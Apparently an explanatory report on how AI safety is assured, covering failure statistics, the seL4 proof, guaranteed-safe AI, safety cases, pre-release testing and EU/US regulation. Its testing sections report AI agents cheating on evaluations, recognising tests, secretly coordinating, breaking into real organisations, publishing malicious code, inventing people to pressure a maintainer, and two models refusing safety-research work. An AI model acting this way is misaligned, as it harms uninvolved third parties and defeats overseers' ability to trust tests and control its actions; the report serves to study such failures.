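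Using the bell curve, a developer can claim a lower failure rate than counting failures alone would support, but only by extrapolating beyond the data, as reliability growth models do. Levy and Perl cite checks against exact answers, in which RoMA's estimates were within 1% for small networks used in aircraft collision avoidance and within 0.17 percentage points for text with typing errors. Errors of that size are acceptable if the acceptable failure rate is a few per cent. But the proposal's main example is an emergency braking system with a target of one failure in a billion hours, and 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times one in a billion.

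The margin for sampling error is also a problem at that level. It comes from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality, by which the number of samples needed to reduce the error to t with 99% confidence is about

n = ln(100) / (2t²)

For t = 10⁻⁹, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, while the zero-failure formula requires only 4.6 billion tests without a failure for the same confidence. At 100 tests a second, the first would take more than 700 million years and the second about a year and a half. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, and a different formula could greatly reduce the number of samples. Their braking example illustrates the procedure but contains no measured results.

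The certificate doesn't cover attackers or inputs outside the agreed range, and the developer must repeat the tests after any material update. For language models, the scores often don't follow a bell curve when the text contains typing errors, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of inputs until the scores fit the curve, but that may leave out the inputs people most need to know about. They accept that general-purpose models remain an open problem. A regulator would struggle to define ε for a model whose uses nobody can list.

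The most useful part of the proposal is that a regulator would have to say publicly how much failure is acceptable. For a narrow use, the developer might then not need a bell curve. If the limit for a model that sorts job applications were one serious error in 100,000, the developer could show that the model meets it by running 300,000 tests without a serious error on a fair sample of real applications. If the limit were one in a billion, the developer would need three billion applications, which is more than any employer has.

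## Can proof or argument take the place of failure data?

Developers who can't run enough tests to show that failures are very rare can still support a claim of safety by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, or by writing an argument that combines tests, design choices and other evidence. Neither method entirely replaces failure data, because a proof depends on assumptions about the world that somebody has to check, and much of the evidence in an argument comes from tests.

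### What the seL4 proof covers

A test shows that a program worked on the inputs tried, whereas a *formal proof* can cover every possible input. *seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, illustrates the difference with a one-line program that takes two whole numbers, x and y, and divides the smaller by the larger. Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and the other with x = 8 and y = 16, run every part of the program without error. But the program fails whenever the larger number is zero, for example when x = −1 and y = 0. Anyone trying to prove that the program never divides by zero would find that case.

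seL4 is a small *kernel*, the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can do damage anywhere in the machine. It has about 8,700 lines of code in the language C and 600 in assembly language. Klein and colleagues wrote a specification in formal logic of what each operation should do, then a more detailed version of how the kernel does it. They proved that the detailed version does only what the abstract one allows, and that the C code does only what the detailed one allows. For instance, the abstract specification lets the kernel run any program that is ready, while the detailed version chooses by priority. The proof lets the other programs on the machine do anything at all, so it holds even if they are malicious.

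A program checked every step of the proof. Trying to match the C code to the detailed specification uncovered 160 bugs, only 16 of which had been found by tests and other checks.

The proof assumed that the hardware, the assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct, and that the compiler translated the C correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* adds that secrets may still leak through the timing of operations, which the proof doesn't cover. Klein and colleagues also point out that proving the kernel correct doesn't make it secure for every purpose, because what counts as secure depends on the application.

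The kernel's record fits this account well. The seL4 project reports no departures from the specification in the verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. The proof seems to have established that the verified code meets its specification, which no realistic amount of testing could have done.

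The proof took about 20 person-years, though, including 11 on work specific to seL4, while designing, specifying and writing the kernel took about two and a half. One later change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on seL4, cites research showing that the effort of verification grows with the square of the specification's size. At that rate, a specification ten times as long as seL4's would need about 1,100 person-years instead of 11. If engineers could divide it into ten independent parts, each the size of seL4's, they would need only about 110.

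### Guaranteed safe AI

seL4's specification describes what happens inside a computer, but most of the harm an AI system can do happens outside it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend proof to those effects. Their scheme has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
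- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a firm upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose an AI system steers a robot around a warehouse, and the specification requires the robot to stop before anyone could touch it. In the world model, people move at no more than 2 metres a second, and the robot starts to brake within 0.1 seconds and slows by 2 metres a second every second. A robot travelling at 1 metre a second needs 0.6 seconds to stop and covers 0.35 metres. A person can cover 1.2 metres in that time. The verifier can therefore approve that speed whenever the nearest person is more than 1.55 metres away. This check doesn't depend on how the AI system chose the route, so the system can be as hard to understand as any other neural network.

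The guarantee fails if someone runs, or if spilled oil lengthens the braking distance. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will really be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1 in 10,000, that is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. Engineers have to estimate ε by comparing the model with the world, because the proof doesn't provide it. If they want to claim that the model is almost never wrong, they face the same shortage of failure data.

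### Can anyone write the world model and the specification?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that any proof will apply only to a simplified and uncertain picture of the world. For example, engineers could prove that software on the Perseverance Mars lander ran as designed, but not that the spacecraft would land. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the three-part scheme only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather start with the harms people worry about.

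*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, argues that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it might state that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Similarly, the warehouse model allows for people walking in any direction. Engineers can also add a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and switches to a simpler, more cautious controller when they differ. Every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, so it is better to write them down where others can check them.

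Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that where nobody can predict people's behaviour, the model should allow for a set of possible behaviours and the verifier should require safety under all of them. This works well when the system remains useful even with a wide margin for uncertainty. A warehouse robot that slows down near people, for example, can still do its job. The approach is much harder to apply to language, because someone who reads an email might do almost anything next, including something harmful. A verifier that allowed for every reaction could never approve an email. Engineers could restrict the set of reactions, but then they would have to show that nobody reacts in any other way.

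The specification raises similar difficulties. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world. A rule against advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Developers could choose something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, but a capable system might then prevent complaints without preventing harm.

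The proposal also argues that an AI system that could carry out a complicated, dangerous plan would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. That may be true, but the model could be in a form that nobody can inspect. The proposal acknowledges that for human behaviour, people may have to choose between a model they can understand and one that predicts well.

The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. The reply concedes that the approach isn't promising for chatbots, and recommends it for subjects scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Dalrymple and colleagues also list narrower devices that would be useful soon, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The synthesiser would block only the pathogens on its list, but it would do so no matter which AI model had designed the sequence.

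### What AI makes cheaper

AI can now write proofs far longer than people could. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that it doesn't matter if the AI invents nonsense, because a small, trusted checking program rejects any invalid proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has about 17 million lines in the programming language Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. That is too long for anyone to read, but Lean's checker accepted it.

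The same methods work on software. Google DeepMind's AI agents helped prove that the encryption code in the messaging app Signal matches its specification (Tom's Hardware, *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*). The agents generated about 1.2 million lines of Lean for the reasoning behind the encryption and 5.3 million for the machine instructions, and flagged about 1% of the code for people to review. The whole seL4 proof, written in a different language, was about 200,000 lines. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* that if the cost of proof falls close to zero, engineers will verify much more than safety-critical programs.

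Most of this saving is in the work that the guaranteed-safety proposal assigns to the verifier. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that someone must still define how a program should behave before an AI can prove that it does. A poor definition can make a valid proof useless. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The checker can't detect that the author forgot to require the output to contain the same items as the input.

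AI can help with specifications too. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that studied three existing programs, wrote specifications for them and proved more than 1,200 theorems with almost no human work. The agents found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. But other results suggest that AI is much better at writing formal statements than at capturing what people mean. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when language models translated plain language into a formal planning language, more than 90% of the translations followed its grammar, but only 25–34% had the right meaning. In *VeriBench*, three coding agents wrote theorems that covered at most about 11% of what the reference specifications contained, by an AI judge's estimate. Better models will probably improve on these scores, but people will still have to decide whether a specification describes what they want, and they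 may discover what it left out only after they start using the program.

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme based on these ideas. The programme began in 2024 to show that advanced AI could help run physical systems, such as power grids, under mathematical guarantees. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that AI had advanced so quickly that the agency no longer saw much value in training specialised models to write the proofs. ARIA later cancelled a planned round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, as its *Safeguarded AI* describes.

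ARIA's reason was the speed of AI progress, including the prospect that dangerous models would become openly available. It didn't conclude that guarantees for physical systems were impossible, and it hopes to return to them. Still, an accurate world model is easiest to write for a computer program. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, who directs the British programme, notes that verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attack by testers in an earlier American project, even aboard a crewed helicopter. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will need to check carefully.

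### Safety cases

Most products are too complicated to prove safe, so engineers argue for their safety instead, in safety cases like the one Waymo uses to judge new software. A *safety case* makes a main claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It supports that claim with smaller claims, evidence for each, and an explanation of why the evidence is good enough. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Under this method, the operator can choose how to make a plant safe but has to convince the regulator that the choice works.

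Safety cases spread to the oil industry after the Piper Alpha disaster. In July 1988, workers on the North Sea platform started a pump without knowing that another shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The resulting leak led to explosions and fires that killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that platform operators submit safety cases, and regulations made this mandatory in 1992. Operators now had to show in advance how they would control such dangers, instead of only following a list of rules.

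A safety case can also hide a danger. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod in the preceding years but had left about 40% of the hazards "open", meaning that nobody had finished dealing with them. In an official review published in 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after some 30 years of flying, so they treated the case as paperwork instead of looking for hazards that the plane's service record hadn't yet revealed.

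### A small safety case for a hospital

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft the letters that patients take home. The draft lists each patient's drugs and doses, and a separate program compares the list with the hospital's records. The hospital's main claim is that fewer than one letter in 10,000 will contain a dangerous drug error. Its case might look like this, with invented figures:

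| Supporting claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 draft in 1,000 contains a dangerous drug error | Pharmacists checked drafts for 3,000 past patients and found no such error | With no failures in 3,000 tests, the 95% limit is 3/3,000, provided future patients are similar |
| The checking program misses at most 6.5% of these errors | Testers put 300 errors into drafts, and the program missed 12 | The program missed 4%, and 6.5% is the 95% limit after allowing for chance |
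| These limits will still apply next year | The hospital will repeat both tests before accepting a new version of the model or the checking program | The old results may not apply to changed software |

If the supporting claims are true and the checking program is equally good at catching the model's own errors, the rate of dangerous letters is at most

0.001 × 0.065 = 0.000065

or about one in 15,000. That meets the target. But suppose a doctor stopped a drug yesterday and nobody updated the records. The model includes the drug in the letter, and the checking program approves it because it uses the same records. If all the model's errors were of this kind, the program would catch none of them, and as many as one letter in 1,000 could be dangerous.

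A reviewer can find this weakness because the case shows how the claims fit together. The hospital might then ask a doctor to confirm each patient's current drugs. Two of the argument's three supporting claims still depend on tests, so it hasn't replaced failure data. But it lets the hospital combine two feasible tests to support a claim that would otherwise require checking about 30,000 letters without finding an error.

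### Arguments for general-purpose models

The hospital's claim is manageable because it concerns one use. In *Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper about advanced AI, Joshua Clymer and colleagues consider a broader claim, that deploying an AI system won't cause a catastrophe, and describe four kinds of argument for it. An *inability* argument is that the system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. A *control* argument is that safeguards around the system would prevent a catastrophe even if it tried to cause one. A *trustworthiness* argument is that the system would behave well even though it could do great harm. A *deference* argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers that the developers have good reason to trust.

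The argument that a model is unable to cause harm is the easiest of these to support with tests. For a more capable model, developers need evidence about how it will behave, which is much harder to get.

Some AI companies have published arguments of this sort. In 2025 Google DeepMind researchers tested whether models could understand their own situation and evade oversight. They argued that a model that failed these tests would almost certainly be unable to do severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly working against its developers. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, also from 2025, concluded that the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not zero. It based this on how the models had behaved in tests and in use, on limits to their abilities, and on monitoring. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with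 its conclusion but not with all of its reasoning. Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

Anthropic's argument depends on the models being unable to fool the tests. If a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested, that behaviour is weak evidence of how it will act elsewhere. An argument that a model is trustworthy can therefore depend on an argument that it is unable to fool the tests, and both may weaken as models improve.

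Akash Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that their work keeps certain risks below limits set by a regulator, a requirement they call *affirmative safety*. The evidence would cover the model as well as the developer's own security, safety culture and emergency plans. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as American law does for drug companies, and it could delay useful products in the same way.

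Feakins and colleagues support safety cases for AI but think most of those written so far start too late. The usual argument is that a finished model is safe to release because testers couldn't find a serious problem. An aircraft manufacturer also has to explain how its decisions throughout the design made an accident less likely, and has to keep the argument up to date until the aircraft retires. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to do the same, for example by considering what information about weapons a model learns from its training data. They also want developers to record each remaining risk and make someone responsible for accepting it. Otherwise, they warn, the case may become "paper safety", a way of approving a decision already made.

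The comparison with aircraft fairly describes the process, but engineers can predict the effect of a thicker wing much better than developers can predict the effect of a change in training. AI developers therefore have to rely more on tests of the finished model. Feakins and colleagues also give a worked example of a case covering deceptive models and help with weapons. It uses published research by various groups instead of evidence about one model, so it shows how to organise a case but not whether a developer could complete one.

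Clymer and colleagues suggest that a regulator reviewing a safety case should compare it with a *risk case*, which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. But people who have to argue that their own product is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. A separate team paid to look for evidence of danger might have asked why so many of the Nimrod's hazards were still open.

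## What have tests before release caught and missed in AI models?

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its most capable model from general release because tests had shown how well it could break into computers. Three months later, models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real organisations' systems during testing, and earlier tests had given little warning of this. These cases suggest that tests measure a model's capabilities better than they predict its behaviour.

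### What developers test

Before release, a developer tests a model's abilities, its behaviour, and how well its safeguards resist people who want to misuse it.

Ability tests look for dangerous skills, such as attacking computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers often run these tests on a version without safeguards, because a refusal would hide the skill. Behaviour tests give the model a chance to do something wrong, such as sabotage research, and testers count how often it does. To test resistance to misuse, testers attack the safeguards with jailbreaks. The UK government reports that testers at its AI Security Institute (AISI) needed minutes to find a "universal" jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. With a later generation of models they needed several hours, about 40 times as long, but they could still get past the safeguards of every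 system they tested.

Developers compare test results with thresholds they set in advance. A model that falls well short of the thresholds can go on sale with ordinary safeguards, while one that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards or a smaller group of users. The results are often unclear. Anthropic found it hard to say whether Claude Mythos Preview, the model it withheld in April, could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The company applied strong safeguards anyway, including filters that check conversations as they happen.

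### The model that Anthropic held back

Early signs in training suggested that Anthropic's Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, so the company spent 24 hours reviewing its behaviour before letting staff use it widely from 24 February 2026. In tests, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore gave it only to selected partners, who could use it to find and repair flaws in important software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a model card (its report on a model's abilities and risks) without selling the model.

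Anthropic's formal safety policy did not require this restriction. The company had concluded under that policy that catastrophic risks remained low. People at the company decided how to act on the evidence from the tests, and another company with the same results could have released the model.

Anthropic also described weaknesses in its own evidence. Mythos Preview scored so highly on many objective tests that they could no longer measure how capable it was. The company had to rely more on trends and on staff impressions, which it called inherently subjective. Late in the process, it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and trust its monitoring methods too much.

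Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called Mythos Preview its "best-aligned" model but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Both can be true, because risk depends on how severe a failure would be as well as how likely it is. An expert mountain guide makes fewer mistakes than a novice but takes climbers to places where a mistake is more likely to kill them.

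A 24-hour review of Anthropic's Mythos Preview missed some of the model's worst behaviour, which appeared only when staff used the model under monitoring. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* explains that long tasks on a network are hard to test in so short a time. It argues that developers still need tests before deployment but should rely mainly on staged release and monitoring.

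For its next generation of models, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5 by invitation only and put a related model, Fable 5, on general release with built-in safety filters, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Language models have outscored experts on written biology tests, which raised the fear that they could teach a beginner to make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined this in a laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. The models' safety filters were off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

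Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core set of three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

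The partial results suggest a modest benefit. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells more clearly than text does. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

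The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give beginners a large advantage in the laboratory, despite the models' high scores on written tests. The result might not hold for later models, which may choose the right DNA sequences more often, or for people who already have laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They published it six months after the trial ended, and two months later Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview might save even experts substantial time.

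Computer-based ability tests can understate or overstate what a model can do. AISI reports that agents score higher when given more computing power, so a test with a tight computing limit can make a model look less capable than it is. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. AISI found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, although it had not prompted any model to cheat, and it thinks its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

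### Models that suspect a test

Behaviour is harder to test than ability because the model may recognise the test (*evaluation awareness*). Tests are hard to conceal. AISI once put an agent in an isolated computer environment and tried to hide who was running it, but the agent still identified AISI by name.

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which makes a good score much weaker evidence of how it will behave after release. Suppose a model suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 scenarios and behaves perfectly in all 960, but misbehaves in half of the other 40. Its failure rate in the test would be 20 in 1,000, or 2%, but the rate would be 50% among users who gave it no reason to suspect a test.

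If testers counted only the 40 scenarios in which the model did not suspect it was being tested, and found no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would still be about 3/40, or 7.5%. Testers also might not be able to identify those scenarios, because models don't always mention a suspicion in their written reasoning.

Suspicion can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. When Anthropic put its models through simulated hacking exercises, every model that did serious harm had reasoned that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole setting as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it thought the computers were real but the people it met were bots or actors. A model may do more harm when it thinks nobody can get hurt, as people do in video games. Testers therefore need to know how a model's suspicion affects its behavior,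 as well as how often it is suspicious.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed case. However, two of the models frequently refused to engage with the work, which left the testers with less evidence of what those models would do if they accepted it.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

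During tests of hacking ability at three organisations, models attacked real targets outside the tests. In this kind of exercise, testers hide a piece of information, called a flag, on a computer and ask the model to break in and retrieve it.

OpenAI intended its agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the exercise, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198.

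Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They believed that the grading program would also check how they had found it, so they looked for a way to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the program had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet. The people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't realise how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

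Anthropic's models were also meant to have no internet access, and were told they had none, but a configuration error left them connected. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed three incidents. In August it found runs that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a nearly identical name, downloaded its users' data and deleted a record. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon an impossible task, but the command to do so didn't work, and it eventually broke into an unrelated organisation's system. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

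The three incidents in the original review involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Behaviour that rare is easy to miss in a small test. But these runs were part of Anthropic's regular testing before release, so the company had the evidence and had not noticed it. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

AISI had given its agents internet access to let them download tools and to test what a capable attacker could do. It did not expect them to act against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people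 to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had accidentally made some tasks look impossible to complete within their limits, which probably encouraged the agents to look elsewhere. But that doesn't fully explain their behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had all the instructions they needed. AISI also had not told the agents not to deceive people, an instruction that had not clearly been necessary with earlier models.

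### What the replays showed

Researchers then restarted models from points in the recorded runs and changed what the models saw. When AISI told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, the model attacked just as often, even though it often agreed, when asked, that the attack would be harmful (The Indian Express, *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*). When Anthropic replayed the same incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

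In the incident with the malicious package, making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did either. It stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. Opus 4.7, by contrast, already accepted that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. When Anthropic added a record showing that the business had existed for years, the share of replays in which the model engaged with the target fell only from 69% to 67%. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the user reduced it to zero. Counting attacks alone would not have revealed that the two models needed different corrections.

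Anthropic also built new simulations based on the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs of a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Rates in ordinary use are probably much lower, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour in these simulations.

None of Anthropic's released models attacked Hugging Face in a simplified version of OpenAI's incident. But Anthropic also deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in conditions that encouraged *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in an unintended way, and that version attacked Hugging Face in 38% of runs. OpenAI had found that complex cheating became more common during training that contributed to its own model. These results suggest that habits a model learns while cheating on training tasks can later lead it to break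 into other people's systems.

### Harm before release

An AI model can do harm before anyone deploys it, so assuring its safety by the time of deployment may be too late. The model mainly responsible in OpenAI's case was a research model that the company never intended to release. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview for weeks before any partner had it. A rule that applied only when a model went on sale would have covered neither case.

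A model may be more dangerous during testing than after release, because testers remove safeguards to measure its full ability. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the protections on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. Anthropic says its public filters would also have detected its three main incidents. But one of Anthropic's internal monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of them.

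Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, Hugging Face and the software maintainer had not agreed to take part. California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in. AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test. It says containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay inside. However, tighter containment may make it easier for a model to recognise a test, and may prevent testers from seeing everything the model can do.

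### Faults found and corrected

Tests have nevertheless found serious faults in time for developers to act on them. Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's hacking ability before a general release, which gave its partners time to repair some of the flaws the model could exploit. AISI caught deception by Mythos 5 while only a limited group could use it. Anthropic has since added simulations of the summer's incidents to its standard tests.

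Later Claude models did better on these tests. Mythos 5 tried to leave its permitted area in 59% of runs of one simulation, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Evaluation awareness doesn't easily explain this improvement. In the hacking exercise, Anthropic found that the two newer models were less likely than Mythos 5 to decide that the situation was simulated, and less likely to do serious harm when they decided it was. Anthropic is still cautious about applying these results to the real world, because the newer models were right when they said that the exercise was simulated.

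In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's previous models. Anthropic based its new tests on faults that had already caused trouble. Before the summer, it had never run a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution, and it thinks its tests probably still have other gaps.

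## What must AI developers show before they release a model?

Testers caught some of these faults in time, but no law in the European Union or the United States required the developers to prove that a model's risk was low before releasing it, and none does as of December 2026. Most of the rules require developers to explain how they manage risk but let them decide how much risk is acceptable.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

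The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates many AI systems according to their use. It lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring, school admissions and policing, and also covers AI that performs a safety function in products such as toys and lifts. Companies that supply these systems will have to manage the risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

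Before selling a high-risk system, the supplier must check it against these requirements in a *conformity assessment*. For most of the listed uses, the supplier does this itself. It reviews its own quality management, design and technical documents, signs a declaration that the system complies, and adds the CE mark that European boilers also carry. An outside body must assess some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, unless the supplier has fully applied the official standards. AI inside a toy or a lift goes through the existing procedure for that product, which may involve an outside inspector.

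A supplier can even conclude that a system whose use is on the list isn't high-risk, for example because it only does minor preparatory work. The European Commission tried to drop the registration requirement for such systems, but Mondaq reports that the attempt failed. Suppliers must still register them in an EU database and write down their reasoning, which national authorities may ask to see.

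These rules most resemble the American system in which carmakers certify their own cars. But a carmaker and its regulator can run the same braking test, while nobody can check whether accuracy is "appropriate" without a number to compare it with. If one hiring program wrongly rejects 3% of qualified applicants and another wrongly rejects 10%, both suppliers might call their accuracy appropriate. The EU wanted technical standards to settle such questions. Under the Act, a supplier that follows those standards is presumed to comply.

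The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Their committees work by consensus among national delegations, which is slow when members disagree about methods. The Act also covers harm to people's rights, such as discrimination, and standards engineers have much less experience with that than with fires or explosions. The committees couldn't simply adopt the existing international AI standards either, because those mostly deal with risks to the organisation using AI, while the Act deals with risks to the people AI affects. The 1914 boiler code was easier to write, because its drafters could calculate the pressure at which a boiler would burst.

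The EU responded by postponing the rules. They will apply to stand-alone systems such as hiring software from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

### General-purpose models in the European Union

General-purpose models, unlike hiring programs, have no stated use, so the AI Act sets separate duties for their developers. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every developer must keep technical documents for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The EU normally counts a model among the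 most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. Under the code, a developer of an advanced model defines its own levels of risk, decides which are acceptable, and normally sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining its decision before it releases the model. The office doesn't have to approve the report. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta hasn't signed.

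The AI Office's main powers apply after release. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, test a model, order corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office first used these powers on 29 August, when it asked developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release.

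The closest older regime is REACH, the EU's chemicals law. It also requires companies to produce safety information, but it doesn't require anyone to judge a product safe before it goes on sale.

### Three American states

Congress has passed no comparable law, but California, New York and Illinois have. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold, and place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

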